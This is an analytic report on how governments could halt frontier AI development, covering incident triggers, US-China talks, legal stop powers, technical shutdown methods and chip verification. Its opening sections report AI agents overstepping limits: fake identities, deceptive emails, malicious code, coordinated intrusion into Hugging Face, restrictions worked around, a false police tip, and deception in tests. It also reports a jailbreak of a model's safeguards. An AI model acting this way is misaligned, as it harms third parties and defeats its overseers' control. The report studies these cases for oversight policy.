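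In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 also submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, and it says no harm resulted.

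The institute tested the innocent explanation that Mythos 5 had mistaken the real world for part of the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret.

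On this evidence, Mythos 5 failed a safety test, and a government that used such tests as a trigger could reasonably have acted. The case is weaker as a warning shot because the testers had removed safeguards that customers' copies would have had.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported smaller incidents in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic judged the impact minimal and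 suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of this would have justified a halt. Haiku 4.5 was a small model already in use, so a ban on new training would not have affected it. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because if a company can take two months to find out what its own model did on a police website, a 72-hour deadline gives little assurance of early warning.

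The Hugging Face incident comes closest to a warning shot. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, two OpenAI researchers said in August that they traced the incident to early May, when agents working on an evaluation of an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partly working attacks and divided up the work.

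The agents had coordinated without being told to and had attacked a real company, and an unreleased model was involved. A government might well have treated this as grounds for a temporary stop, at least at OpenAI. But the incident fell far short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, and OpenAI could investigate and recover. Officials would also have needed to know how much the agents' behaviour depended on the evaluation's set-up. If they had insisted on complete answers before acting, though, they would have lost the speed that makes a warning shot useful.

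OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of tests alone. It had planned to release the model in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

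This would count as a failed safety test, and so trigger a halt, if a government adopted the company's own standard. Adopting it would be a mistake, because a company should be able to reject a model for faults much milder than an emergency. If each rejection could shut down the industry, companies would have a strong reason to lower their standards or test less. A government would need a separate standard for more serious faults, and access to the company's test results. It would also have to monitor how the company used the shelved model internally.

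No case is very relevant to whether governments are about to lose the ability to stop AI development. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress is more relevant, but nobody has agreed how large the speed-up would have to be to indicate an emergency.

### The US-China channel

An international halt needs a trigger that at least the United States and China recognise. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents,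 with the next round of talks in November.

The White House calls these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to systems that outperform humans at everything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials had proposed alerts before the summit for incidents that count as national security threats. The White House announced no such definition.

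Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what either side would have to report or what should happen after an alert. China's public summary did not include Bessent's points about testing and human control.

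Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention the incident channel. On 24 November, an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round had taken place.

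This is far from an agreed trigger. MIRI's staged route to a treaty puts a channel like this two stages before the halt. A working channel would let one government tell the other that something had gone wrong, but neither has promised to stop anything in response. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

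The channel could still keep one country from mistaking a technical accident for an attack. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that this could happen without shared criteria for giving notice and responding. The danger exists whether or not anyone halts AI development, which may be why both governments were willing to address it first.

### Plans for an emergency

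The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) traces to a US-Soviet agreement of 1987. Washington and Moscow still each run a centre around the clock. Many of their messages are notices defined in advance by treaty, such as warnings of missile tests, so the officials on duty do not have to decide whether an event is worth reporting. An AI channel would need similar definitions, but these will be harder to write because an AI's misbehaviour may build up over months instead of being a distinct event like a missile launch.

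The American and Chinese experts who warned of having only minutes to respond proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The first two rules would at least let a government know that certain events were violations.

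Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have come closer to defining a trigger for a halt. In a March 2024 statement from Beijing, they proposed red lines for AI development. They said, for example, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses. These are limits on what a model can do, so a government could act on test results without waiting for an attack. In Venice that September, participants called for emergency preparedness agreements that would commit national AI safety authorities to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. A tripwire is a trigger in the sense used here, but the statement did not specify which test scores or events would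 set one off.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, examines how to respond when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It divides the response into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Escalation looks like the weakest of these in the 2026 cases. OpenAI's agents left their notes on the company's own systems, and Haiku's false tip reached a police website. In both cases, the evidence existed well before anyone who could have ordered a response knew what it meant.

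## Ordering the halt and holding it in the first weeks

An official who learns of an emergency in time still needs the legal power to order a halt and a physical way to carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another paper from MIRI, uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. It argues that humanity should have one even if people disagree about whether to use it. The United States, the European Union and China each have some of the parts, but their AI laws deal mostly with products already in use, and a halt has to reach models still in training.

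### Who can order a halt

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. None of the seven is an American federal law. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York don't authorize anyone to interrupt a model.

An American president would therefore have to rely on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training. The legal site Lawfare warns that the act fits disputes about AI safeguards awkwardly, because Congress designed its main powers for steel mills and tank factories. The act also lapses unless Congress extends it, and the extension that Lawfare reported ran only through September 2026.

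*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that emergency legislation may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. One candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the act covers dealings in property that foreigners have an interest in, but bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model and its answers. The act would be hard to use against an American company training a model in the United States with American staff.

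The European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power applies to models on the European market, so a company could withdraw its model and keep training the next one. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but it doesn't give any public authority the power to press it.

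Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend its generative AI service if it refuses to correct a problem or if the circumstances are serious. Perez thinks China wrote these rules to control information, and he found nothing in them about stopping a training run. But his survey covers only rules on AI, and China and the EU may both have broader emergency powers in other laws.

Several American proposals would give the government more power over AI, though most would not restrict training. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would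 let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that companies could challenge a block in federal court and that the negotiators had published no text.

In a June essay, Amodei too asked only for a power to block deployment. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that the government should also be able to block risky training, which is much closer to what a halt would require.

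Companies can stop without being ordered to, but their own policies leave them a lot of discretion. OpenAI has promised to halt further development of any model that reaches its "Critical" risk level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it continued development.

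The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not change this. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord recommends outside auditors and suggests that Congress might later turn its steps into law, but it does not mention halting an AI system.

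### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government forced two frontier models offline, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

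The government acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

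Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If this is right, the alarm was probably false, or at least wasn't about anything new in Fable 5.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Commerce often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, yet applied to foreigners everywhere. The Review also doubted that answering a foreigner's question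 counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and all users had access again the next day, nineteen days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. DW reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter tied the decision to lift the controls to such commitments.

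The episode shows that an American company may obey a stop order within hours even when it disputes the facts and the legal basis is doubtful. But the order only stopped people from using two models. Anthropic kept the weights, its other models stayed online, and it could still develop new ones. Its competitors were unaffected. The order may have made the problem harder to fix because, as Rozenshtein warned, it could lock out some of the researchers best able to help.

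### How the machines stop

The simplest way to stop a training run is to order the company to stop it, and this works today. The operator cancels the job and the chips go idle. The company loses little work, because the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, stays in storage. This makes the halt easy to obey, but the company can just as easily break it by resuming from that checkpoint.

Stopping AI agents that are already at work is harder. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to other tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If an operator cuts off one tool, the agent may find another. Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already sent. Each place may be controlled by a different firm, and none of the laws he examined requires the firms to act together. He compares this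 to the Conficker computer worm, which spread from November 2008. The companies that worked together to contain it did so voluntarily, and one participant recalled that nobody could force them to do anything.

His study of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm also suggests that better laws would not be enough. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible but nobody had provided for one, the missing element was usually legal authority, though for physical harms and AI agents it was usually technology. Two language models did the first round of classification and agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, so these results are rough.

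Cutting the electricity to a data centre also works today, provided its batteries and backup generators are off too. It does not depend on the company's cooperation, but the same building may serve millions of customers, and a sudden power cut can destroy logs that investigators need. The cut also leaves the weights intact. An official would need legal authority to order it, and none of the AI laws in force that Perez surveyed covers the chips or the power supply.

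Inspectors could instead disconnect the chips from one another. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over fast cables. Without those cables, each server can use only its own chips, typically eight. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips described earlier would take 308 years on eight. The server could still run many existing models for customers. The inspectors could then seal the sockets or leave cameras, and they would not need to read any of the company's code.

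Barnett and colleagues gave their highest rating for technological readiness to data-centre controls of this kind and to periodic inspections, meaning that neither faces a technical obstacle. But there is no agreement that lets foreign inspectors into the data centres.

The most ambitious method would build the halt into the chips. A security module on each chip would check for a valid licence key and shut the chip down when the key expired. Several governments would have to approve each renewal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which countries hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its own key. The chips would stop by default, so nobody would have to send a stop command during a crisis.

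The length of the licence would determine how fast such a halt took effect. If licences lasted 30 days and chips renewed them on different dates, chips would run for another 15 days on average after a government refused to renew, and the last would stop after 30. Daily licences would stop every chip within a day, but a day-long fault in the renewal system could shut down AI services around the world. One government could also threaten to withhold its key in an unrelated dispute. Requiring three of five governments to refuse would weaken such threats, but it would also prevent two governments with good evidence of danger from stopping the chips.

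Shared-key chips could not be used in an emergency today. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware controls their lowest readiness rating, which they reserve for technology without even working prototypes. Chips already in data centres would also keep working without a key unless someone modified or replaced them.

A government could also stop the production of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on this. Advanced chips come from a few dozen large and fragile factories, and rivals could use satellite images and electricity data to check that a factory had closed. A moratorium would leave existing chips running, so it could not end an emergency by itself. But both sides could confirm it early, while still arguing about access to data centres.

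### Who stops first

Game theorists call the basic problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to halt or continue. In this invented example, higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
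| US halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China halts, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If China continues, the United States gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. The United States therefore does better by continuing in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had halted.

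Verification can change this. Suppose that if one country secretly continues development, the other has an 80% chance of quickly catching it and would then resume its own, so that both get 1. The cheating country's expected payoff is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 4) = 1.6, while the country that kept its word can expect (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8.

| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| US halts | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
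| US continues | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, each country now does better by halting if it expects the other to halt, as long as the chance of detection exceeds one in three. Late detection would deter less, because the cheating country would keep part of its gain. If either country expects the other to continue, it still does slightly better by continuing too. Good verification therefore makes a joint halt stable once it exists, but does not by itself bring one about.

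The first table also assumes that a country benefits from racing ahead alone. Leaders who think uncontrolled superintelligence would kill their own citizens too might value that outcome at 2, or much less, instead of 4. If the other country halted, halting would then be the better choice even without verification. People who agree about how hard verification is can still disagree about a halt, partly because they disagree about what the winner of the race would get.

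If the United States stops first, it gives up some of its lead over China. MIRI's draft treaty puts that lead at about six months, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses a figure of around seven. A one-month American halt would shrink the lead by at most about a month, or by less if Gan is right that followers slow down when the leader stops. The United States could therefore stop first for a few weeks and ask China to follow, as long as it was ready to resume if China refused. A year-long halt could use up the whole lead. China has no overall lead to lose, but it would fall further behind if it stopped first.

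Fear that a rival will gain is therefore a good reason for a country not to halt alone for long. As the second table shows, a joint halt removes most of that fear if cheating is likely to be detected and both governments are willing to try.

Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even though he and Xi had just agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026). As long as he holds to that position, Washington can only halt alone or not halt at all. That strengthens the case for a short halt over a long one, and for preparing verification in advance.

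### The first month: an illustration

This scenario is invented but draws on events in 2026. Engineers at an American company find that an unreleased model has been inserting hidden flaws into the training code for its successor. The company stops its training run and phones the government. Other companies have models of similar ability, so officials begin to consider a general halt.

In the first hours, the most likely failure is that the warning reaches no one who can act on it. Under California's law, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not specify what the office should do with them. Perez notes that a June 2026 federal executive order gives AI security tasks to five senior officials but names none of them as the lead. The AI company may also not understand its own evidence yet. OpenAI, for example, took four days to trace the attack on Hugging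 Face to its own agents.

By the end of the first day, the president has ordered every American company to stop training runs above a threshold and to preserve the weights and logs. Most of them probably comply, as Anthropic did with the June order. The danger now is a badly worded order, like the June one, which was meant for foreigners but also shut out Americans. Officials writing in a hurry might forbid so much that hospitals and banks lose services they depend on, or might fail to cover smaller experiments that improve models without crossing the threshold.

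During the first week, American diplomats show the evidence to Beijing and ask China to halt too. Chinese officials may suspect a trick to protect the American lead. Neither government wants to be the only one to stop, so the most likely failure is that each waits for the other. They could reduce this risk by halting in small steps. On an agreed day, for example, each could close a few chip factories and shut down one large data centre, then move on to the next group once both were satisfied that the other had complied. If one country cheated at the first step, the other would have lost only a few days.

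Suppose this works. By the end of the first month, inspectors have disconnected the chips in the largest known data centres on both sides. No second incident has occurred. The halt may be the reason, but many people see this as proof that it was unnecessary. Companies are in court, investors are losing money, and officials are receiving requests for exemptions, some of them reasonable. The most likely failure at this stage is that a government gives in and lets the halt lapse. In June, the first lawsuit that Harvard Law Review mentions came eleven days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

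After the first month, the governments would still need to hold out for about 90 days, because MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days to find and register every large cluster. New construction would be a minor worry during those 120 days, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far at around four months. The greater risk would come from existing chips that nobody had declared.

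## Finding and counting the world's AI chips

Governments cannot directly count chips that nobody has declared. They can work out how many chips factories have made, subtract the ones they can account for, and search for the rest:

missing chips = chips made − chips at registered sites − chips in warehouses or in transit − chips confirmed destroyed

Suppose, with invented figures, that factories have made 40 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors have counted 38.5 million in data centres and 1 million in warehouses or in transit, and have confirmed that 200,000 were destroyed. The other 300,000 might be in a secret project, spread across thousands of offices, or missing only because of bad records.

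In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how member countries would find and count AI chips. Each country would search its own territory, and the others would check that it had not overlooked or hidden any chips. Checking is harder because a country's own police can demand sales records and enter buildings, while a foreign government mostly has to rely on satellites, informants and whatever access the treaty gives it.

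### Following chips from the factory

The count starts with production because so few companies are involved. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate the chip supply chain. If any of the best chips are missing from the count, a secret factory is therefore unlikely to have made them.

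Inspectors can check a chip company's figures against those of its suppliers. Epoch AI tracks three components: the wafers on which TSMC makes the processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory, a company that has bought 8.8 million stacks but declares only a million chips would have to explain what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Epoch AI uses component figures in much the same way to check its estimates of chip sales, according to its *AI chip components documentation*.

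Sales records then show who bought the chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from Dell, Supermicro and others that build the chips into servers. Foreign inspectors could check a sample of these records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

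Chips become harder to follow after the first sale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the first buyer may be a server assembler, and that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. The final owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their chips from cloud companies. American companies also often build data centres abroad. A useful register would have to list the owner, the user and the location separately.

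Owners would also have to declare every cluster above the treaty's 16-chip limit. Governments could encourage owners to come forward by buying their chips, or by offering cheap electricity to those who moved their chips to a monitored site. Governments might also buy broken chips and certify that they had been destroyed, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

### How many chips there are and who has them

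The best public figures on the world's stock of AI chips come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company accounts, customs records and news reports. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later Epoch AI estimate implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reported Epoch AI's finding that the largest data centres held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the computing power in use, which implies a total of about 44 million.

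Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it doubles about every nine months. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales of new computing power rose roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful on average, so inspectors would need to record each chip's model as well as count the chips.

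Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five companies could declare most of it. But the other 29% equaled the computing power of more than 6 million Nvidia H100 chips, and its owners are much harder to list.

These estimates are good enough for studying the industry but not for enforcing a treaty. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. A central estimate of 40 million could therefore mean anything from 27 million to 60 million, and a gap that wide could hide a very large secret project. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chip companies and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' records, preferably with a serial number for each chip.

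### Why a small gap matters

Even an accurate count could miss enough chips to break the treaty. Suppose that somebody gathers 100,000 unaccounted H100-equivalents in one place, and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second:

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second

10^24 ÷ 10^20 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

Someone with 100,000 of these chips could exceed MIRI's Strict Threshold in an afternoon. In 90 days, they could perform almost 8 × 10^26 operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. In a world stock of 40 million chips, inspectors could find 99.75% and still miss these 100,000.

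The same percentage also represents more chips each year. If inspectors missed 1% of 40 million chips, they would miss 400,000. After another year of 2.6-fold growth, 1% would be more than a million. Barnett warns that AI chips will spread if governments do nothing, and that enough untracked chips could undermine a halt even if most of the world's chips remained easy to track.

Percentages are more useful to inspectors under Plan A, because the monitored companies would resume development and a secret project would have to overtake them. Under a treaty with a fixed limit on training, legal developers would stop advancing, so the number of hidden chips would matter more.

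### Searching for the largest clusters first

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The table lists their deadlines and how useful they think satellite images would be.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it | Usefulness of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
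| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

Most of the deadlines are close to the time a cluster of the relevant size would need to train a forbidden model. The exceptions are the largest clusters, which could finish on the first day, so Scher and colleagues want governments to be tracking every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect.

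On the first day, inspectors would go to the big data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. By day 10, they would be investigating sites that use unusual amounts of power, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. By day 100, clusters of under 1,000 chips would be moving to secure facilities, with foreign inspectors accompanying the major transfers.

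This timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, while the treaty's main text allows 120 days. Two years is probably more realistic, since satellites cannot help and the chips may have changed hands several times. For these clusters, Scher and colleagues would rely more on sales records, tips, and police posing as buyers or sellers of chips.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the records. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power at the time, and more than six times the size of the hidden cluster in the example above.

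The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first added up the chips in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80%. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each handled per year. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both figures depend heavily on guesses about unobserved sales.

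Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

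Nvidia's check on Megaspeed compared import records with the machines in the building, as treaty inspectors would do on a larger scale. It found a gap of 50,000 chips but could not show where they had gone. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records, so neither sales data nor financial intelligence would reveal them.

China could probably find many of these chips if it wanted to. Epoch AI notes that selling them is not illegal within China, so dealers advertise them and owners could register their chips without admitting to a crime. The United States would have more trouble confirming that China had declared them all.

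Chips made in China raise a similar problem. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei's chips do not appear in Nvidia's sales records, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and their accounts.

### Hidden and military data centres

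Researchers can already find many large data centres without help from their owners. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, the project had used satellite images and permits to cover 86 sites with 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The researchers sometimes found sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's.

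By December, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, though the true share could be between 30 and 79%. Many of the remaining sites may be too small or too recent for the researchers to have examined, so they are not necessarily secret. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, and governments can require owners to report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods as an independent check on permits and company statements.

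Satellite images are better for finding a large site than for measuring it. Epoch AI estimates a site's power use partly from the number and size of its cooling fans, and TechSpot reported that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans spin.

There is less public information about China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese clusters as minimums because so much remains unknown. Researchers can still study a large Chinese site from abroad. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and Huawei's documents to examine a campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimated that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers and had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

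None of these companies was trying hard to hide. A government trying to hide a data centre might put it inside a mountain, but the data centre would still need electricity. If Anyone Builds It notes that power lines usually run above ground, and that burying them is slow, expensive and hard to conceal. Diesel generators would need no power lines, but running 200,000 chips would take about 20 tank trucks of fuel a day. A government could more easily put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has a large power supply, so Scher and colleagues would inspect smelters.

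Chip efficiency also affects the chance of discovery. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, according to Cottier and Bye, so a secret data centre that used them would need more electricity and be easier to find. As chips improve, the same computing power will need less electricity and become easier to hide.

The planners are confident that governments could find most large data centres, but they do not estimate the chance of finding one that a government is deliberately hiding. The nearest figure is Epoch AI's central guess that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which concerns shipments rather than buildings. For illustration, suppose that inspectors had a 25% chance each year of finding a secret site. The site would have a 42% chance of staying hidden for three years (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Those odds might deter a project that needed a decade, but in 90 days 100,000 chips could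 provide more compute than was used for Grok 4. Inspectors would therefore have to find the site while its owner was still building it or buying chips.

Inspectors may know where military data centres are but have no permission to enter them. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips inside. Even a state with nothing to hide would then struggle to convince its rivals of that. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips.

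As a compromise, inspectors could measure the electricity supplied to a military site without entering it. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so a 10-megawatt supply could run at most about 7,000 H100s. That would rule out a very large project, but 7,000 H100s could still exceed the Strict Threshold in under two days. To rule out a smaller violation, inspectors would need access to the building, or at least to its computers, and would also have to check what the chips were doing.

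### Chips that report their location

Governments would have less searching to do if chips reported where they were. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres:

300 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

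A server in Singapore could use this test to confirm that a chip in Malaysia had not been moved to mainland China. The owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from a computer closer to the server.

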